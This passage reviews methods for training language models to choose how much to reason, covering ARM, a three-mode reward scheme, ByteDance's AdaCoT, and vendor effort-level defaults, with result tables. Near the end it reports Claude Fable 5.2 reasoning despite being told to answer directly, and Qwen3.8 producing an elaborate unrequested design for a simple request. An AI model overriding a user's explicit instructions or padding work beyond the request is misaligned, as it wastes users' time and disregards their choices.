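The scaling encourages variety rather than brevity. If all four formats solve a question, the reward early in training favours using each a quarter of the time, even though a direct answer would be enough. By the end, the reward depends only on accuracy, so a format earns nothing extra for using fewer tokens. ARM's token savings may come partly from the length weighting it keeps and partly from short formats remaining in use until the model could use them well. The scaling also cannot promote a format that no rollout in a group uses. *ARM2* (2025), a successor with five formats, adds a length penalty to the bonus for rare formats. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) similarly combines a diversity reward with a bonus for efficient formats and a penalty for overlong responses.

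The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model did on seven tests of common sense, mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

| Setting | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 46.2% | 13 |
| Always short reasoning | 65.9% | 428 |
| Always code | 67.5% | 497 |
| Always long | 74.5% | 1,047 |
| Model chooses | 72.0% | 766 |
| Long only if the brief formats disagree | 75.2% | 1,856 |
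| Separate model trained with ordinary GRPO | 73.2% | 1,173 |

Wu and colleagues report that their model scored less than one point below ordinary GRPO, but that figure comes from a majority vote over eight responses. With a single response, the three model sizes scored between 1.2 and 2.1 points lower. When using its long format, the model did slightly better than the GRPO model, so learning the other formats did not damage the long one. Training took about half as long because the responses were about half as long.

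Most of the token savings were on easy subjects. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the model used 136 tokens instead of the GRPO model's 491 and was three points more accurate. On AIME 2025 it saved nothing. Within the mathematics tests, there is little evidence that it used long traces on the questions that needed them. On GSM8K it scored 89.2% with 305 tokens, and a random mixture of forced short and long reasoning with the same average length would score 89.1%. On competition mathematics the figures are 73.9% and 73.6%. This comparison is slightly unfair to the model, since reserving long traces for hard questions makes those traces longer.

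Another of ARM's settings treats disagreement between formats as a sign that a question is hard. The model answers in all three brief formats and writes a long trace only if the answers disagree. The decision to reason further is therefore based on three attempts, whereas a control token depends on the question alone. On CommonsenseQA this setting used 228 tokens, compared with 259 for always reasoning at length, and was 1.8 points more accurate. On GSM8K it used 777 tokens, compared with 426. Direct answers to GSM8K questions are usually wrong, so the three formats rarely agreed, and 80% of the time the model wrote a long trace in addition to the three brief answers.

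### Three modes with token limits

Kassenaar and colleagues let a model choose among three modes, called NoThink, Short and Long. NoThink is for answers with as little reasoning as possible. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with no supervised warm-up. A NoThink answer counts as wrong if it runs past 1,024 tokens, and a Short answer if it runs past 3,000. Long has no limit of its own, but training cuts off every response at about 16,000 tokens.

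For a right answer with $L$ tokens after the control token, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{NoThink}} = 1.3 \times 0.99984^{L}, \qquad r_{\text{Short}} = 1.2 \times 0.99994^{L}, \qquad r_{\text{Long}} = 1.$$

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a response without a control token gets −0.5. For correct answers of equal length, NoThink gets a higher reward than Short up to about 800 tokens, and Short gets a higher reward than Long up to about 3,000. Kassenaar and colleagues describe each mode as the best choice over its own range of lengths.

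But the model chooses between answers of different lengths. It might compare a NoThink answer of 500 tokens with a Long one of 5,000, and a correct Long answer earns a reward of 1 whatever its length. A correct answer in a brief mode earns at least that much if it stays within the mode's limit, since the reward is still 1.10 for NoThink at 1,024 tokens and 1 for Short at 3,000. The Long mode is therefore the better choice only on questions where the brief modes fail more often or run out of room. Some invented questions show how each mode can be the best choice.

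| Question | Accuracy: NoThink, Short, Long | Tokens: NoThink, Short | Expected reward: NoThink, Short, Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95%, 95%, 96% | 300, 700 | **1.18**, 1.09, 0.96 |
| Medium | 60%, 85%, 90% | 600, 1,600 | 0.71, **0.93**, 0.90 |
| Hard | 10%, 25%, 60% | 900, 2,500 | 0.11, 0.26, **0.60** |

The middle mode is best in the second row by a small margin. If its accuracy there were 82% instead of 85%, Long would be best, and Short would no longer be best on any question.

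The original model never writes a control token unprompted. For the first 45 of the 90 updates, Kassenaar and colleagues therefore forced two of the eight rollouts into each mode and left the other two free. Free rollouts without a control token lowered the group's mean reward, which gave the forced ones an advantage. The model began writing control tokens on its own at about update 20.

A balance term then discourages the model from settling on one mode. After subtracting the group's mean reward, the trainer adds

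$$\beta_{\text{bal}}\left(\tfrac13 - f_m\right)$$

to the advantage of a rollout in mode $m$, where $f_m$ is that mode's share of the free rollouts and $\beta_{\text{bal}}$ is 1. If NoThink makes up 5% of them, each of its right answers gains 0.28. The trainer adds a positive correction only to right answers and a negative one only to wrong answers, so balancing never punishes a right answer or rewards a wrong one. Wrong answers in the Long mode are also exempt, because that mode gets the hardest questions.

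Adding the term after subtracting the mean should let it work even in a group that uses only one mode, where a change to the rewards would cancel out. But the exceptions weaken this advantage. When Long is too common, its right answers get no correction because the correction would be negative, and its wrong answers are exempt. The term then has no effect on a group with only long answers, and the brief modes can recover only through groups that still contain them. The term therefore protects better against a collapse to short answers than against a collapse to long ones.

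From update 60, Kassenaar and colleagues gave every right answer the same reward, and by update 85 they had faded the balance term to zero. At update 90 the model still used all three modes, with NoThink in about 20% of its rollouts, Short in 32% and Long in 47%. But the token limits alone had kept the modes apart for only five updates. With equal rewards and no limit of its own, the Long mode has no disadvantage on easy questions, so longer training might well have shifted the model towards it.

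Kassenaar and colleagues also trained separate models that always used one mode. The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs, with token counts in brackets.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6% (4,743) | 83.1% (1,930) | 24.8% (12,266) |
| NoThink only | 66.8% (1,096) | 75.7% (336) | 12.1% (3,768) |
| Short only | 72.7% (2,030) | 75.6% (440) | 19.2% (7,259) |
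| Long only | 80.2% (4,507) | 83.7% (1,665) | 26.4% (11,881) |
| Model chooses | 78.2% (2,810) | 78.1% (459) | 24.9% (10,716) |

On MATH-500, the model that chose its mode scored within 1.4 points of the original. According to the paper's summary, length fell 41%, from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens. On GSM8K the model used 76% fewer tokens but lost five points, which is a lot for a test where long reasoning takes little compute.

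Randomly mixing answers from the Short-only and Long-only models to match the average length of the model that chooses its mode would score 75.1% on MATH-500, 3.1 points below that model. The difference is 2.4 points on GSM8K and only about 0.3 points on AIME. Because these models were trained separately, some of the gain may not come from choosing well. But the model's choices did follow MATH-500's difficulty labels, which it never saw in training. It used NoThink most on the easiest of the five levels, Long most on the hardest, and Short most in between.

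### Why the same idea failed on Countdown

Kassenaar and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse of their two-mode model to the uniform difficulty of the Countdown puzzles, but the puzzles came in two levels of difficulty. Long reasoning did not help at either level, because correct solutions took only about 300 tokens and extra tokens did not help the model solve the remaining puzzles.

Even when a token limit forced the modes apart, accuracy at each difficulty level was nearly the same in both. A model could therefore tell easy puzzles from hard ones perfectly and still have no reason to treat them differently. Strengthening the balance term did not keep the model using both modes. Neither did setting the bonus between the value that made it always answer briefly and the value that made it always reason at length.

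Responses in the Short mode had also become about as long as those in the Long mode. Kassenaar and colleagues concluded that the three-mode model needed an enforced length limit in each brief mode and more varied training questions. Choosing between modes helps the model only if the limit makes the brief mode fail on some questions. On Countdown, a limit could not cause such failures because the correct solutions were short enough to fit within it.

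### Penalties for too little and too much reasoning

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, took a different approach for a much larger model. Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCoT*, used a model with 150 billion parameters, of which about 15 billion are active for each token. They had another model label each training question according to whether it needed reasoning, using written principles about complexity, expected depth and subject. The reward for response $r$ to question $x$ is

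$$R(x,r) = R_{\text{base}} - \alpha_1 P_{\text{miss}} - \alpha_2 P_{\text{over}} - \gamma P_{\text{fmt}}.$$

$R_{\text{base}}$ measures the quality of the response. Each $P$ is 1 or 0, for leaving out reasoning that the question needs, for reasoning needlessly, and for breaking the format. (Here γ is the weight of the format penalty, not a brevity bonus.)

Let $q_L$ and $q_S$ be the average quality of a response with and without reasoning. If a question is labeled as not needing reasoning, the model should reason only when $q_L - q_S > \alpha_2$. If it is labeled as needing reasoning, the model should reason whenever $q_L - q_S > -\alpha_1$, even if reasoning slightly lowers the quality. The label therefore only changes the threshold for reasoning. The number of tokens doesn't matter, so a needless trace of 100 tokens is penalized as much as one of 10,000.

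Lou and colleagues chose labels over direct comparison because it is hard to know how the model would have responded in the other mode, especially on subjective tasks. Labels make the method usable for conversation and creative writing, which most other methods leave out. However, a label made in advance doesn't reflect what the specific model can do, and they note that a different model would need recalibration.

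Training had two stages of reinforcement learning, first on mathematics and then on general questions. Reasoning helps on almost every mathematical problem, so the first stage pushed the model towards reasoning on everything. After this stage, the model reasoned on practically all of 1,000 everyday prompts, although only about half were labelled as needing it.

To fix this, Lou and colleagues masked the loss on the token after the opening thinking tag during that stage. That token decides whether the model reasons, and they masked it so that training on mathematics could improve the reasoning without directly changing the choice. RPO, the method of Kim and colleagues, does the opposite and trains only the control token.

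| Model | Agreement with the labels | Share of needed reasoning that it did | Share of its reasoning that was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After warm-up | 79.5% | 61.6% | 95.9% |
| After mathematics, no masking | 50.6% | 100% | 50.3% |
| After mathematics, with masking | 81.3% | 67.0% | 93.8% |

The masked model's choices barely shifted, even though training on the other tokens kept changing parameters that the choice depends on. Masking suits a training stage whose questions all favour the same mode, but it only preserves what the model has already learned, so a model that never trained on the mode token would not learn to choose.

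In the second stage, Lou and colleagues trained the choice again with four pairs of penalties and tested the results on 15 public benchmarks.

| Penalty for missing reasoning | Penalty for needless reasoning | Average score | Share of responses with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 59.7% | 43.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 62.8% | 53.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 64.4% | 67.7% |

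A separate model that never reasoned scored 47.7%, and one that always reasoned scored 65.0%. A random mixture of those two with the second row's share of reasoning would score 56.9%, about six points below the model in that row. The benchmarks range from factual questions to olympiad problems, and some of this advantage may come from recognising the subject. When Lou and colleagues told the adaptive models to reason every time, they scored between 64.8% and 65.7%, so learning to skip reasoning had not made their reasoning worse.

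The penalties had a less predictable effect on everyday prompts. The last pair favours reasoning the most, and the model with that pair reasoned most often on the benchmarks. On everyday prompts, however, it reasoned in only 37% of the cases that needed it, compared with 80% for the second pair. A developer who tuned the penalties on benchmarks alone would have misjudged how the model responds to ordinary users.

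Lou and colleagues then ran the second model on a test set drawn from ByteDance's production traffic.

| Platform | Tokens, always reasoning | Tokens, adaptive | Share with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 377 | 117 | 3.2% |
| PC | 1,376 | 405 | 12.5% |

That is a saving of about 70% on both platforms, much more than most of the mathematical results suggest, because most real requests are simple. These figures don't measure answer quality. The evidence on quality comes from the benchmarks, where the same model reasoned on more than half of the questions and still scored 2.2 points lower than the model that always reasoned.

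The model chose better when it first wrote a sentence about how complex the question was. After the warm-up, this raised its agreement with the labels from 79.5% to 85.8%. Lou and colleagues left this step out of the later training because the model would have had to write that sentence for every request, while only a few needed reasoning.

### A mode chosen by the model and an effort level chosen by the user

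Most of the methods so far leave the choice to the model. Released models usually combine this with an effort level, which the user or developer sets before the model reads the question. If $e$ is the effort level, the policy becomes

$$P(c, a \mid x, e) = P(c \mid x, e) \times P(a \mid x, c, e).$$

The effort level can change how often the model reasons, through the first factor, and how much it writes when it does, through the second. The trainer fixes the brevity bonus in Thinkless for everyone, whereas an effort level lets each user choose how to trade length against answer quality. The model still has to distinguish between questions, because the effort level can't.

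Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, lists five effort levels for current Claude models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. It describes the level as a signal about behaviour, not a strict token budget. At low effort, Claude still thinks about difficult problems, but less than at higher levels. The setting affects tool calls and visible text as well as thinking, although on Claude Fable 5.2 it barely changes the length of the reply. The guide also says that no level guarantees that Claude will think on a given request. Only a separate limit on output tokens firmly caps the cost.

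OpenAI offers seven effort settings: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Each model accepts only some of them. At a given setting, the models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. A separate "pro" mode does more work on each request and can be combined with any effort setting the model supports. Raschka (2026) notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the GPT-5.6 family came in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings.

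Docker, whose software connects to many developers' models, documents different thinking controls for two earlier generations of Google's Gemini. Gemini 2.5 takes a number of thinking tokens, with 0 for none and −1, the default, to let the model decide. Gemini 3 takes a named level (minimal, low, medium or high). Users know the maximum number of thinking tokens when they set a token budget, but not when they choose a named level, because the model then decides the amount.

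The names of effort levels don't correspond to fixed amounts of reasoning. Anthropic warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5, and advises developers to retest every level with each new model.

Several of the newest models no longer let developers turn reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject "none" as an effort setting, and developers can't turn off adaptive thinking on Claude Opus 5.5, though Claude can still skip thinking on a simple question. This gives users less power to insist on a short answer. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, Claude Fable 5.2 still thought before answering even when told to answer directly.

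### What developers disclose about the training

These guides explain how to use the settings, not how a model learned to follow them. Anthropic gives one technical detail, which is that the service writes the effort value into the prompt, so the model receives it as part of its input, much as Qwen3 receives a flag in a message. Anthropic's guide doesn't specify which examples or rewards taught the model what the value means, or whether anything like a control token is involved.

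A reward could produce the behaviour that the guides describe. A trainer could put a level in the prompt and charge for each token, as *e1* does, but at a different price for each level. A response of quality $R$ with $T$ tokens would then earn

$$R - \lambda_e T,$$

where $\lambda_e$ is the price at level $e$. The model would write more at higher levels, where tokens are cheaper, and still write less on easy questions, where extra tokens gain little. Supervised examples of different lengths could have a similar effect, so the behaviour alone can't show which method a developer used.

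AdaCoT, by Lou and colleagues, is better documented. They added instructions such as "always reason" and "never reason" to a small part of the warm-up data and changed the target responses to match. In reinforcement learning, they included such instructions in some of the prompts and penalised the model for disobeying them. This taught one model both to decide for itself whether to reason and to follow a user's instruction when there was one, but the only options were reasoning on or off.

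Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) presents a 975-billion-parameter model with adjustable levels of thinking effort, which can also be set from within the software that runs it as an agent. Because its weights are public, outside researchers can measure how its behavior changes across levels, examine the activations behind a decision to think, and train the model further to test an explanation. With a closed model, they can only make similar behavioral measurements through the developer's service.

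### When the default decides the cost

Many people never change the effort level, so the default determines how much they pay and how long they wait. Defaults differ widely. Tinfoil, a company that hosts open models, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as models that always reason, and that do so at maximum effort unless the user lowers it.

| Model | Can the user turn reasoning off? | Default effort |
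|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Medium |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below | Medium |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Yes | Xhigh |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | No | Max |
| GLM-5.3 | No | Max |

The default effort level can also change between models without the user noticing. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a program that sets no level runs one level lower after switching to Opus 5.5.

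Qwen3.8 27B, an open model from Alibaba small enough to run on a good laptop, shows how much the default effort setting can matter. The model offers low, medium and xhigh effort, and its documentation recommends xhigh, the default, for complex tasks. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked it to write code for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. At the default setting, the model took 21 minutes and used 22,276 tokens for reasoning and 3,223 for the drawing. With reasoning off, it used 3,715 tokens and finished in a little over two minutes.

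The reasoning improved the drawing. Willison called the slow one by far the best pelican he had got from a model on his own machine, while the quick one had a misshapen bicycle frame and feet that missed the pedal. He still didn't think the improvement was worth a 21-minute wait. One drawing at each setting is little evidence of the average gain, but the sevenfold difference in tokens came from a setting he had not chosen.

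The model also adapted little to an easier request. When Willison asked for a drawing of a circle, again at the default level, the model wrote in its trace that the request was simple. It then reasoned for several minutes about colour palettes and animation, and produced an elaborate moving design he had not asked for. He recommends starting with low effort or no reasoning.
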